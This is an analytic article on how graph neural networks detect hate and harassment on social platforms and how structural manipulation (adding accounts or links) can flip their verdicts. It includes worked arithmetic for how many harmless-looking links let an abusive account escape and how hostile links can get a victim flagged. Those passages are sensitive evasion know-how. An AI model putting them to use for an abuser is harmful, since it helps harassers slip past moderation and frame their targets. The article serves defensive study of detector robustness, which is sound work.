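# Structural manipulation of graph neural networks that detect toxic content and harassment on social platforms

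## How platforms use graph classifiers, and what an abuser can change

Social media platforms use automated classifiers to find hate speech, harassment and the accounts responsible for them. The simplest classifiers examine one item at a time, such as the text of a single post. A graph classifier also uses the item's connections, such as who shared the post, whom its author replies to and which accounts follow one another. The usual graph classifier is a graph neural network (GNN), which classifies items in a network by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours.

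The links often carry information that the text lacks. But users create those links, including the users the classifier is meant to detect. Someone who controls a few accounts can therefore alter part of the evidence about another account or post. Structural manipulation means changing a classifier's output this way, by adding or removing accounts, posts or links without changing the content being judged.

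### A platform as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes and edges, where each edge joins a pair of nodes. On a platform, the nodes are accounts, posts or comments, and the edges are follows, retweets, replies or shares. A node's degree is the number of edges it has. Follows and retweets have a direction, while friendships run both ways.

The designer chooses what counts as a node or an edge, and published datasets differ considerably. *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* (2018) introduced a graph of 100,386 users that later studies have reused. An edge from one user to another records a retweet. *You too Brutus! Trapping Hateful Users in Social Media* (2021) treats those retweets as a stand-in for follower links, which the dataset lacks. TwiBot-22, a Twitter dataset for finding automated accounts, is much larger. According to *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor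 Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025), it has four types of node (accounts, tweets, lists and hashtags) and 14 types of relation, including following, liking, quoting and replying. *Network Analysis of Cyberbullying Interactions on Instagram* (2025) builds a separate small graph from the comments under each post, in which an edge's weight increases each time the same two people interact.

Every node also has features, which are numbers that encode things like the text of a post, the age of an account or its follower count. Usually, very few nodes have labels. In the Twitter retweet graph, annotators labelled 4,972 of the 100,386 users, 544 of them as hateful. The classifier learns from the labelled nodes and predicts labels for the rest.

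### Message passing

Nearly all GNNs work by message passing: in each layer of the model, every node's representation is updated from a mix of its neighbours' representations. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit this one scheme. For the classifiers that matter here, a layer looks like this:

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = U\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} \alpha_{vu}\, W h_u^{(l)}\Big)$$

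Here $v$ is the node being classified, such as an account, and $h_v^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers that represents it after $l$ layers. The initial list, $h_v^{(0)}$, contains the account's own features. $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $u$ is one of them. The matrix $W$, which the model learns in training, transforms each neighbour's numbers, and the weight $\alpha_{vu}$ sets how much neighbour $u$ counts. The function $U$ combines the weighted sum with the account's own representation. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for each label.

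Each layer lets the model use information from accounts one link further away. With two layers, a common choice, how the model classifies an account depends on its neighbours and their neighbours, many of whom the account's owner has never heard of.

Three designs recur throughout the literature, and they differ mainly in the weights:

- The graph convolutional network (GCN), from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, uses the fixed weight $1/\sqrt{d_v d_u}$, where $d$ is a node's degree plus one, because the model treats each node as its own neighbour too.
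- GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, draws a random sample of neighbours of fixed size, combines them (in the simplest version by a plain average), and joins the result to the node's own representation.
- The graph attention network (GAT), from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, learns to compute each weight from the features of the two linked nodes, and scales the weights so that they sum to one.

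In a GCN, a neighbour's weight depends only on counts of links. For an account with three links, $d_v = 4$. A neighbour with eight links has $d_u = 9$ and gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{36}$, or one sixth, while a celebrity with 399 links gets $1/\sqrt{1600}$, or one fortieth. In a GAT, the weight depends on features, some of which the owner of the neighbouring account wrote.

Hamilton and colleagues also designed GraphSAGE to handle nodes that were absent during training, such as new Reddit posts. Kipf and Welling had trained and tested their model on one fixed graph, with every node present from the start. Moderation systems need to handle new nodes because accounts and posts arrive all the time. But this also means that a new account can affect a verdict the same day it is opened, without any retraining.

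Some systems classify a whole graph rather than a single node, such as a conversation or the cascade of shares that spreads a post. The layers work as before, and a final step called the readout merges all the node representations into one, for example by summing or averaging them. An outsider can manipulate this kind of system more directly, because anyone who replies to a conversation adds a node to the graph being classified, whereas an outsider can change only the surroundings of a classified account.

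### Why moderators add a graph to text analysis

Text filters work best on open abuse. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) sorts implicit hate speech by what a reader needs in order to recognise it. Some comments allude to a group through a historical event and look like nonsense to anyone who misses the reference. The meaning of others depends on the situation. Calling a woman "brave" for wearing something, for example, may be praise in one thread and mockery in another.

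Context helps classifiers detect coded language, but it doesn't have to come from a graph. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) had a language model write background for each post and gave it to the classifier along with the post. This raised F1 by up to 3 points on implicitly hateful tweets and up to 6 on misogynous memes. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of hateful items the classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Since background text can help without a graph, coded language alone is a fairly weak reason to build one.

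Repetition is a better reason to use a graph. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media*, point out that bullying researchers define bullying by repetition and an imbalance of power, while many computational studies just label single posts as offensive. Counting each user's offensive posts only partly solves this problem. *From Perpetrators' Digital Footprints to Behavioral Communities* (2026), a study of Bengali cyberbullying, treats anyone with at least three bullying comments or replies as a perpetrator, but acknowledges that this threshold does not measure repetition against a particular victim. Edges between accounts distinguish three insults to one person from three insults to three strangers, which a per-user count treats the same.

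*The View from the Other Side* (2017), which reports the views of members of the Reddit forum Kotaku in Action, describes "dogpiling", in which one person receives a flood of messages from many people. Each message may be mild, and a sender may not realise that hundreds of others are doing the same. The harm comes from the number of messages, which a graph represents as edges that end at one node. A classifier that reads messages one by one has no access to that number.

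Some of these floods are organised. *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023) compares raids on the live-streaming site with "brigading", in which a loosely coordinated group attacks one target at the same time, and also treats the raids as mass abuse through illegitimate accounts. Accounts that act together leave a pattern in the graph even if each one's posts look ordinary. Huang and colleagues see the ability to detect such patterns as a main advantage of models that combine text with relations.

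The last reason is homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. Hateful users in the 2018 Twitter retweet graph were densely connected to one another, so a user's neighbours helped indicate whether that user was hateful. Researchers often measure homophily as the share of edges that join two nodes with the same label, and it varies between networks. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan cite a large study of the Chinese network Renren, where fake accounts sat inside communities of real users instead of clustering together. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, explains that GCN-style averaging works less well in such a graph because it blends the features of the two groups.

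Links to abusive accounts are also ambiguous evidence, because the victim of a pile-on has dozens of them, and so does anyone who argues back. A model that ignores the direction and type of links may have trouble using the graph alone to tell the victim from the ringleader.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An abuser may want an abusive account or post to pass as harmless, or may want to get a harmless person flagged.

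Evasion is manipulation of the input to a trained model, without changing the model itself. Poisoning is manipulation of the data from which the model learns, for instance by planting misleading examples or wrong labels. On a live platform the two can overlap, because accounts created for evasion in March may well be in the data when the company retrains its model in June.

Node injection is structural manipulation that adds new nodes, such as new accounts, without changing existing ones. It suits social platforms, where anyone can sign up but few can edit a stranger's links. The budget is the number of accounts or links that the attacker may control or add in an experiment or under a guarantee. A result means little without a stated budget, because an attack that needs two thousand accounts is much harder to carry out than one that needs two.

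Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box experiment the attacker knows the detector's internal details, whereas in a black-box experiment the attacker does not. Black-box attackers often train a surrogate model to stand in for the detector, hoping that whatever misleads the surrogate will also mislead the detector.

Wang, Qiao and colleagues (2023) define one such threat in *My Brother Helps Me*, a study of detectors of automated accounts on Twitter. Their attacker can add only one new account and one new link, and must get both the original account and the new one past the detector. The attacker cannot inspect the detector because, they reason, companies guard their detection models as key assets. They also assume that anyone can collect the surrounding social network from the site, so the attacker knows it. This assumption is weaker where follower lists or replies are private,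 because the attacker then has less data to train a surrogate model.

### What an ordinary abuser controls

Experiments differ in how much power the attacker has, and in some the attacker has more than any real user does. The table shows what an ordinary abuser, who has no inside access and can't break into other people's accounts, could plausibly do.

| What a classifier may use | Can the abuser change it? | Limits and exceptions |
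|---|---|---|
| Own posts, comments and profile | Yes | Rewording a post is a change of content; adding or deleting posts changes the graph |
| Own outgoing links: follows, retweets, replies, shares | Yes | Blocks, private accounts and rate limits narrow the choice |
| New accounts of one's own | Yes, at a cost | Sign-up checks may stop some of them |
| Followers and accepted friend requests | Only through others | The abuser's other accounts can supply some |
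| Replies, shares and reports received | Only through others | The same exception applies, and provocation can draw replies |
| The platform's device and login data | No | New activity adds entries but does not edit old ones |
| Past records: sign-up date, earlier suspensions | No | A new account starts without a history, which may itself look suspicious |
| Other people's accounts, and the links among them | No | The abuser can still attach new links to many of those accounts |

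Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan argue that a fake account can easily manipulate its profile and content but has little or no control over its position in the graph, because other people decide whether to accept its requests. This holds for friendships, but much less for retweets, replies and most follows, which need nobody's consent. If the model ignores the direction of edges, as Kipf and Welling's GCN does, an unrequested follow makes the follower a neighbour of the person followed, which changes the model's evidence about that person.

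The rows also interact. Someone with ten accounts can have nine of them follow the tenth, which turns "only through others" into "yes". The price of accounts limits this, but it need not be high. Cresci-15, another Twitter dataset, contains 3,351 fake accounts that researchers bought from three online markets.

The rows marked "no" are the most useful to a defender. For example, several sign-ups from one internet address can expose a group of accounts before any of them has posted. Academic researchers rarely have such data, so their studies mostly test detectors that work without it. For that reason alone, a platform's own detector may be harder to fool than the published ones, though a study of public data cannot show by how much.

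### Counting errors when abuse is rare

Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive, and runs a detector on every account before anyone has tried to manipulate the detector.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless accounts | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |

Recall is the share of abusive accounts that the detector flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless accounts that it flags, here 990 of 99,000, or 1%. Even at that low rate, more than half of the 1,790 flagged accounts are harmless, so precision, the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, is only 45%. Accuracy, the share of all accounts classified correctly, is 98.8%, but it is almost useless to a moderator because a detector that never flagged anyone would score 99%.

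Most detectors give each account a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which accounts are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Many papers therefore report the AUC (area under the curve), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen abusive account scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

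Research datasets usually contain far more abuse than this imaginary platform. *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* (2021) explains that hateful content is sparse, so researchers have often skewed their samples towards it by searching for particular words. In the Twitter retweet graph, 10.9% of the annotated users are hateful, and in Cresci-15 most of the accounts are fake. If the same detector keeps its recall of 80% and false positive rate of 1%, raising the share of abusive accounts from 1% to 10.9% increases its precision from 45% to 91% and its F1 from 57 to 85.

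Clean error is the share of targets that a detector misclassifies before any attack. For the 1,000 abusive accounts, it is 20%, because the detector misses 200 of them. If someone then manipulates the graph around all 1,000 and 300 go unflagged, including those 200, it would be true but misleading to report that 30% escaped detection. The manipulation changed 100 of the 800 classifications that had been correct, or 12.5%.

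## What studies of hate and harassment detection show about graphs

### The first large test

Until 2018, most research on hate speech detection classified individual posts. *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* classified users instead, and gave the model the retweet graph. The researchers collected about 2.3 million retweet links and up to 200 tweets per user, then marked every user who had used any of 23 terms typical of hate groups. Because a keyword search alone would have found mostly the crudest hate, they also spread these marks through the graph, giving a partial score to anyone who retweeted a marked user. They sampled users to label from four bands of this score, and three to five crowdworkers judged each user from the whole profile.

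Hateful users directed 41% of their retweets to other hateful users. GraphSAGE reached an AUC of 95.4 (on a scale of 100), compared with 88.4 for the best model that ignored neighbours, a set of boosted decision trees. The gap in F1 was wider, at 67 against 52. GraphSAGE also led by almost five points of AUC in predicting whether Twitter later suspended the account, a label that didn't depend on annotators.

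GraphSAGE's gain probably came from the content of the neighbouring accounts. Simple network statistics don't explain it, since the decision trees scored 88.4 with or without follower counts and measures of how central each user was.

The study's design may overstate how useful the graph is, though. The researchers chose which users to label partly based on whom those users retweeted, so the labelled hateful users may be more tightly connected than hateful users on Twitter generally.

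### Closer comparisons of graph and text

Later work on the same data found a smaller advantage. *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* compared seven models. The best version of GraphSAGE reached an AUC of 90.8, and logistic regression on text and user features reached 89.9, so the lead shrank from seven points to less than one. GraphSAGE kept a clearer lead in F1, at 57.5 against 51.7 for the best model without network data. The two studies didn't use identical features or settings, so it's hard to say what caused the difference, but the seven-point lead depends on more than the retweet graph.

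*You too Brutus! Trapping Hateful Users in Social Media* extended the comparison to more text models and a second platform, Gab, a loosely moderated social network. The Gab graph consists of follow links among 47,000 users, 798 of them labelled. The main measure is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for hateful users and for everyone else. The best graph model, AGNN, learns how much weight to give each neighbour. When the models trained on 80% of the labelled users, AGNN scored 78.7 on Twitter and 83.3 on Gab, against 75.8 and 78.4 for the best text models. With only 5% of the labels, the gap grew to 6.5 points on Twitter and 5.8 on Gab. Performance with few labels matters because labelling a user means reading through their posts.

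Adding a graph didn't always help. On Gab, the GCN and the GAT both scored 75.8, below a simple classifier that used the same text features but no links. The comparison also put the text-based approach at a disadvantage, because BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, received only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each user's combined posts.

DeepWalk ignores text and represents each account only by its position in the retweet graph. It scored 77.9 at classifying users in the Twitter data, higher than every text model.

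A further experiment on Gab measured how far AGNN relied on neighbours. The researchers took the hateful users in the test set and replaced the numbers representing their text with the average for non-hateful users, leaving the links unchanged. AGNN still labelled as hateful 51% of the users it had correctly identified from their real text. When the researchers instead gave non-hateful users the average text of hateful ones, only 7% of those AGNN had correctly labelled non-hateful kept that label. So having hateful neighbours was often enough for AGNN to label a user hateful despite harmless-looking text, but harmless neighbours rarely outweighed text that looked hateful. Because neither test changed any links, the experiment doesn't show how many links would have to change to alter a user's label.

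The same reliance also causes AGNN to miss hateful users. The researchers examined up to 20 hateful users whom the text model caught but AGNN missed. Of the ten accounts that most influenced AGNN's classification of each user, an average of six were non-hateful. Someone who posts hate but is connected mostly to non-hateful accounts is hard for this kind of model to detect, even if nobody arranged those connections to avoid detection.

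The learned patterns carried over between platforms in at least one direction. When trained on Gab and tested on Twitter, AGNN scored 74 and the text model scored 58. The text model scored slightly higher than AGNN when they were trained on Twitter and tested on Gab.

### Whom the errors fall on

Text classifiers flag harmless African-American users more often than other harmless users, partly because their dialect shares words with abuse. *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* tested whether a graph reduces this bias. The researchers identified 136 African-American users from their dialect and checked them by hand. Of these, 128 had a "harmless" label. A neural network with text and user features wrongly flagged 26 of the 128 (20.3%), compared with 14.8% of other harmless users. The best GraphSAGE model flagged none of the 128 and 11.1% of the others. The researchers attribute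 this to people often connecting with others of the same race, so that a user's connections give the model some context for how a word is being used.

The model had no false positives in this group, but it seems to have flagged nobody, hateful or not. Its accuracy for the group was 94.2%, or about eight errors in 136 users, and exactly eight of those users had a "hateful" label. The researchers concluded that half of the misses were annotators' mistakes. However, another of the missed users had posted anti-LGBT hate, and Twitter had suspended the account. The group is also small. Zero false positives among the 128 users not labeled hateful is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 2.3%.

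Across the whole dataset, links to hateful neighbours contributed to GraphSAGE's errors, even without an attacker. More than half of the harmless users it wrongly flagged had hateful neighbours, compared with 3% of those it correctly cleared. The wrongly flagged users also used more words from hate lexicons, so their links may not have been the only cause.

### Posts, comment threads and memes

Other studies classify posts or conversations, and the links in their graphs are often not social ties. *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks* (Kulkarni, Masud and colleagues, 2023) sorts 51,367 tweets in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two into hateful, offensive, provocative and neutral. *Improving Cyberbullying Detection with User Interaction* (Ge, Cheng and Liu, 2021) classifies whole comment sections on Instagram and on Vine, an app for six-second videos. *Graphically Speaking* (Nouri, Cointet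 and Clavel, 2025) classifies individual Reddit comments, and *MEMEWEAVER* (Italiani, Gimeno-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) looks for sexist and misogynistic memes.

| Study | What the links are | Who can add to them | F1 without the graph | F1 with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Follows and retweets around the author | The author, followers and retweeters | 47.2 | 47.1 |
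| Ge and colleagues, Instagram | All comments in a section, weighted by similar content and timing | Anyone who comments | 77.6 | 81.0 |
| Ge and colleagues, Vine | The same | Anyone who comments | 68.1 | 69.4 |
| Nouri and colleagues | Replies in a thread | Anyone who replies | 74.5 | 76.2 |
| Italiani and colleagues, English memes | Learned similarity among memes processed together | Anyone whose meme enters the same batch | 71.8 | 77.4 |

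For the comment sections, the score without the graph comes from the best rival model. The other rows compare a graph model with its own text or image model used without the graph.

The follower network in the first row added nothing overall. One likely reason is that the task was to classify tweets, and many authors had posted both hateful and harmless ones. An author's followers are the same for both, so they can't help the model tell the two apart. The graph also encoded the positions of the surrounding accounts but not their text. Kulkarni and colleagues reached 49.5 with their HEN-mBERT model, which combines the graph with the author's other tweets and similar labelled examples. Their main comparison doesn't include a version with those two additions but without the graph, so the graph's share of the gain is unknown.

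Ge and colleagues avoided reply links because most comments address the owner of the post, which produces a star-shaped graph with little information. Their model, TGBully, links every comment to every other and learns a weight for each link from how similar the two comments are and how far apart in time. This was meant to capture repetition, such as several people making the same insult within minutes. TGBully also received users' earlier comments on Instagram, or their profile descriptions on Vine, so its results can't be attributed to the graph alone. The gain on Vine is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and each test there covered only about 97 comment sections.

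The Reddit study has the clearest example of context changing a comment's meaning. Annotators labelled the reply "No u" as abusive because it belonged to an exchange that began with a homophobic insult. The insult was three links away, and the model classified the reply correctly only with three or more layers. Yet the average gain was modest. The share of abusive comments the model caught rose from 70.7% to 74.1% among those that annotators could judge only with context, and almost as much, from 81.7% to 84.2%, among those that needed no context. The annotators recorded whether they needed context almost only for abusive comments, so a model that simply flagged more comments could raise both figures.

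To keep the graphs small, Nouri and colleagues retained only the original post, the path of replies leading to the comment, and a few highly rated comments from elsewhere in the thread. Users can therefore influence which comments enter the graph just by voting.

The largest gain from using a graph was on memes, but the test conditions were unusual. The model links memes in the same batch, 41 at a time in the English test, and half of the test memes were misogynistic. Batches from a real platform would contain far fewer misogynistic memes, and the study doesn't test the model on such batches. On a second dataset, of sexist memes in English and Spanish, the graph improved F1 in two of three configurations and reduced it in the third.

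### Against strong language models

There is little evidence on whether a graph still helps when the alternative is a strong language model. Nouri and colleagues left large language models out of their main comparison, saying that commercial models lack transparency and that large models take several seconds per comment, while their own takes 100 to 200 milliseconds. They gave smaller language models the surrounding comments as plain text, which barely changed the results.

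Italiani and colleagues directly compared a graph model with several general-purpose models that were given instructions but no training examples. On English memes, the graph model had an F1 of 77.4, compared with 74.8 for Qwen2.5-VL, the best of the general-purpose models, and 73.1 for GPT-4o-mini. On the English and Spanish memes, Qwen2.5-VL scored 70.0 and the basic graph model scored 67.9. The graph model moved ahead, to 71.6, only after the researchers gave it image captions written by a version of Qwen2.5-VL.

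In January 2026, the graph model did slightly better than general-purpose language models, but the comparison was uneven because only the graph model had trained on the 9,000 labelled English memes. Those language models are also far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Brook and Markov's background text, which needed no graph, could also raise F1 more than the reply graph did on Reddit, though the datasets differ.

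For conversations, a strong language model that reads the whole thread may well make the graph unnecessary. Retweet and follow networks are harder to replace because they contain information that the posts lack. The case for graphs is strongest in detecting hateful users, but none of these studies compares a current language model with a GNN on that task. That comparison matters for security as well as accuracy, because a platform that gains nothing from links has no reason to let them affect its verdicts.

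### Resistance to rewording

One argument for graphs is that they make a detector harder to fool. Beatty (2020) tested a version of this idea in *Graph-Based Methods to Detect Hate Speech Diffusion on Twitter*. He reconstructed how 10,074 tweets with at least ten retweets each had spread, and trained classifiers to separate hateful and abusive tweets from normal ones using only the sharing graph. For comparison, he trained four text classifiers and attacked them by adding typos, deleting spaces or appending the word "love".

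The attacks lowered the text classifiers' F1 scores from between 56 and 67 to between 33 and 52. The best graph classifier, a GCN, scored 42 according to the results table. (The text of the paper gives 40 and the abstract 58, but only 42 fits the precision and recall in the table.) The attacks did not change its score because the GCN never received the words. Half of the twelve scores for attacked text classifiers were still above 42. The more useful finding is that the GCN caught 116 hateful tweets, 12% of the total, that every text classifier missed.

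An earlier version of the work, *Classification Methods for Hate Speech Diffusion* (Beatty, 2020), calls the graph methods "hard to manipulate". The experiment can't support that claim. A detector's verdict can be written as $f(x, G)$, where $x$ is the wording and $G$ is the graph. Rewording replaces $x$ with $x'$ and leaves $G$ unchanged. If the detector ignores $x$, rewording cannot change the verdict, even if the detector is no better than chance. Structural manipulation replaces $G$ with $G'$, and showing that $f(x', G) = f(x, G)$ does not show whether $f(x, G')$ equals $f(x, G)$.

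A detector that ignores wording depends entirely on input that other people can alter by sharing. In Beatty's logistic regression, the features with the largest weights described how quickly retweets arrived and how many steps they travelled from the original tweet. The people who retweet determine both. Beatty assumed that any attacker acts alone, which would make the sharing pattern difficult to change. He left coordinated groups for future work.

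*Deep Learning Approaches for Detecting Adversarial Cyberbullying and Hate Speech* (Azumah, Elsayed and colleagues, 2024) cites the experiment without that caveat, as evidence that graph-based models are robust to adversarial attacks and outperform text-based ones. The experiment tested only attacks on wording, and before those attacks every text classifier outperformed every graph classifier.

### The missing attack experiments

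A limited literature search found no published experiment that attacks a GNN that detects hate, toxicity or harassment by adding or removing accounts or links, though one may exist. The structural attacks it found concern fake news, bots and fraud.

The closest result, which Azumah and colleagues summarise, is from Grolman and colleagues, who evaded hate speech detectors by changing patterns in a user's behaviour instead of the content of the tweets. In black-box tests with a surrogate model, 75% of the attacks carried over to the target. This suggests that signals other than text can be manipulated. But the detectors used tables of features rather than message passing over a graph, so the result gives no estimate of how many accounts or links it would take to fool a GNN.

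Attack results from other tasks are relevant because detectors for those tasks often use the same models as harassment detectors. But harassment differs from those tasks in ways that could make an attack easier or harder.

Many abusers are ordinary people who want to keep their accounts, whereas bot operators and fraudsters can discard an account and open another. When Beatty ran a bot-detection tool on the sources of his 10,074 tweets, only 94 scored above 0.5 for the probability of full automation. A person with one main account and perhaps a few spares controls far fewer accounts than a bot network, so an attack that needs hundreds of accounts is a poor guide to what that person could do. Hate raids and pile-ons, however, involve groups with many more accounts, some of which may belong to real people who join in willingly.

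The labels are also less certain. Unlike whether software runs an account, which is a question of fact even if the answer is hard to find, whether a user is hateful is partly a matter of judgement. Annotators also make mistakes. When the racial bias researchers reviewed 20 users labelled harmless whom GraphSAGE had flagged, they decided that five were hateful. They also reviewed users labelled hateful whom GraphSAGE had missed, and attributed 40% of those errors to wrong labels. One person labelled hateful had been condemning the genocide of Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar. An attack counts as successful when it makes a correct verdict wrong, so if the label is wrong, a correction may be counted as a successful attack. With labels this noisy, a small measured effect would be hard to interpret.

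Finally, harassment differs from false news in that the victim is often a node in the same graph, and an attacker may want to get the victim's account flagged. None of the detection studies above reports error rates for victims, so it's unknown how often these models flag them even without an attack.

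## Why a few added links can change a verdict

A GNN classifies an account partly by averaging over its neighbours, so anyone who can add neighbours can shift the average. Even without attack experiments on harassment detectors, this mechanism suggests that their verdicts are sensitive to added links. A small hypothetical detector shows how large the shift can be.

### A detector worked by hand

Suppose every account has a toxicity value between 0 and 1, based on its own posts, and the detector computes

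$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{own toxicity} + 0.5 \times \text{mean toxicity of neighbours}$$

The detector flags any account that scores 0.5 or more. It uses one round of message passing with weights chosen by hand. A real GNN averages in much the same way, but it handles many numbers per account and learns its weights, so the counts below don't predict how many links a real attack would need.

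An abusive account with a toxicity of 0.6 and four neighbours at 0.8 scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.70, so the detector flags it. If the account gains five harmless neighbours at 0.05, the mean of all nine neighbours is 0.383, the score drops to about 0.49, and the account escapes detection. Its posts and original neighbours are unchanged. If the detector ignores the direction of links, the owner doesn't need spare accounts, because following five harmless strangers is enough.

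An account with forty neighbours at 0.8 also starts at 0.70, but five harmless additions only bring it down to 0.66. Escaping now takes 46. In general, let $n$ be the number of existing neighbours, $m$ their mean toxicity, $a$ the toxicity of each added neighbour, and $t$ the neighbour mean below which the account escapes, which is 0.4 here. The number of additions $k$ must satisfy

$$k > n\,\frac{m-t}{t-a}$$

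In the example the fraction is 0.4/0.35, or about 1.14, so the attacker needs slightly more than one new neighbour for every old one.

Accounts with few links are therefore the cheapest to manipulate. They include throwaway accounts, but also the accounts of ordinary people with a handful of contacts. (Experiments on news posts, covered in the next section, measure the effect of degree directly.)

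The number of harmless neighbours an account needs to escape detection also depends on its own posts. If their toxicity were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the neighbour mean would have to fall below 0.1, which would take 57 harmless neighbours instead of five. Added links are most effective when the text is borderline, as with coded language, which is also when a moderator most wants help from the graph.

### Extreme neighbours and ordinary ones

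In statistics, an average's breakdown point measures how well it resists bad data. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) defines the breakdown point of a GNN's averaging step as the smallest fraction of inputs that someone must control to move the result arbitrarily far.

If toxicity could take any value, one added neighbour would be enough to change a verdict based on a mean. A new neighbour at −1.3 would pull the mean of five neighbours down to 0.38 and the score to 0.49. An account with forty neighbours would need one at −16, so having many neighbours gives little protection against an attacker who can choose any value.

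A median is much less sensitive to an extreme value. With four neighbours at 0.8 and one at −1,000, the median is still 0.8 and the score is still 0.70. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) proposes replacing the weighted mean in a GCN with a median or a trimmed mean. The median has a breakdown point of 1/2. The trimmed mean discards a share $\alpha$ of the values at each end before averaging, and its breakdown point is $(\lfloor \alpha n \rfloor + 1)/n$, where $n$ is now the total number of inputs. With ten neighbours and $\alpha = 0.2$, an attacker would need to control three of them.

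But an attacker doesn't need extreme values. The next table gives the account's score, calculated with either a mean or a median, as the attacker adds harmless-looking neighbours with a value of 0.05.

| Neighbours added | 4 old neighbours, mean | 4 old neighbours, median | 40 old neighbours, mean | 40 old neighbours, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
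| 4 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 5 | **0.49** | **0.33** | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 41 | **0.36** | **0.33** | 0.51 | **0.33** |
| 46 | **0.36** | **0.33** | **0.499** | **0.33** |

Bold scores are below the threshold. Against ordinary-looking neighbours, the median fails at five additions, as the mean does, and the account ends up with a much lower score. With forty old neighbours, the median fails sooner than the mean, at 41 additions instead of 46.

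A breakdown point of one half only helps while the attacker's neighbours are in the minority. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) calls 0.5 the best possible value, because once most of the inputs are false, a rule that treats all neighbours alike can't tell which ones are genuine. For an account with four real contacts, five added links are enough to make false neighbours the majority. Researchers have tested robust averaging as a defence, and it may still help in practice, but its breakdown point guarantees little for accounts with few links.

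### Framing a harmless account

The same arithmetic can get a harmless person flagged. Someone might have a toxicity of 0.4 because they quote the insults they receive or swear back at the people sending them. With four neighbours at 0.05, their score is 0.23. If six accounts with a toxicity of 1.0 then link to this person, the neighbour mean rises to 0.62 and the score to 0.51, and the detector flags the account. A text-only detector with the same threshold would not have flagged it.

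This matters more for harassment than for most other uses of graph classifiers, because harassment creates such links. Bot operators have no particular reason to contact the accounts they imitate, but abusers reply to their victims, tag them and share their posts. Six hostile accounts would be a very small pile-on. A detector can therefore make this mistake even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Many of GraphSAGE's false positives in the Twitter retweet data had hateful neighbours, which fits this pattern.

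Whether the victim is at risk depends on which links the detector averages over. Suppose every design below counts the accounts' original four links.

| Links that count | Harmless account after six hostile accounts link to it | What the abuser at 0.6 needs in order to escape |
|---|---|---|
| All links, ignoring direction | Flagged, at 0.51 | To follow five harmless accounts |
| Only outgoing links | Safe, at 0.23 | To follow five harmless accounts |
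| Only incoming links | Flagged, at 0.51 | Five harmless-looking accounts that link to the abuser, which could be the abuser's own |
| Only mutual links | Safe, at 0.23 | Five harmless-looking accounts that link back |

A detector that counts only outgoing links classifies people by the contacts they choose. This protects victims, but it also lets abusers control the evidence, since they can add five respectable contacts in a minute. Mutual links are the safest choice in this table, but a detector restricted to them would discard most replies and retweets, including the many one-way messages that make up a pile-on.

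A better design would use separate weights for follows, replies sent and replies received. The model could then learn that receiving a hundred insults is a sign of being a victim. An abuser could exploit this by using spare accounts to insult the main one, but that would take more effort than following strangers, and the insults would expose the spare accounts to detection.

### Homophily, depth and degree weighting

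The invented detector treats toxic neighbours as evidence of toxicity. A real GNN learns to do so from training data in which linked accounts tend to share a label. This homophily makes the graph both useful for detection and worth manipulating. If links in the data were unrelated to labels, a well-trained model would give neighbours little or no weight, and adding links would do little harm.

Graphs whose links mostly join different kinds of node, called low-homophily graphs, are not automatically safer, because a model can learn that pattern too. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) re-tested seven attack methods in more than 453,000 experiments. Changing one link made four models with no special defences misclassify an average of 34% of targets in low-homophily graphs and 28% in high-homophily graphs. With five links changed, the average was higher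 in high-homophily graphs, at 52% compared with 47%.

When a detector has more than one layer, people can influence its verdict on an account without linking to that account. Suppose the example detector runs twice, using each account's first score in place of its toxicity the second time. Suppose also that each of the abusive account's four neighbours is linked to three other accounts with a toxicity of 0.8. The abusive account's final score is then 0.74. If five harmless accounts link to all four neighbours, but not to the abusive account, the score falls to 0.64. No number of such accounts could push it below 0.56, because the abusive account's own posts and its neighbours' posts still count. Influence from two steps away is weaker than influence from direct links, and here it could change the verdict only for an account that was already closer to the threshold. Extra layers let more distant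 accounts influence the score.

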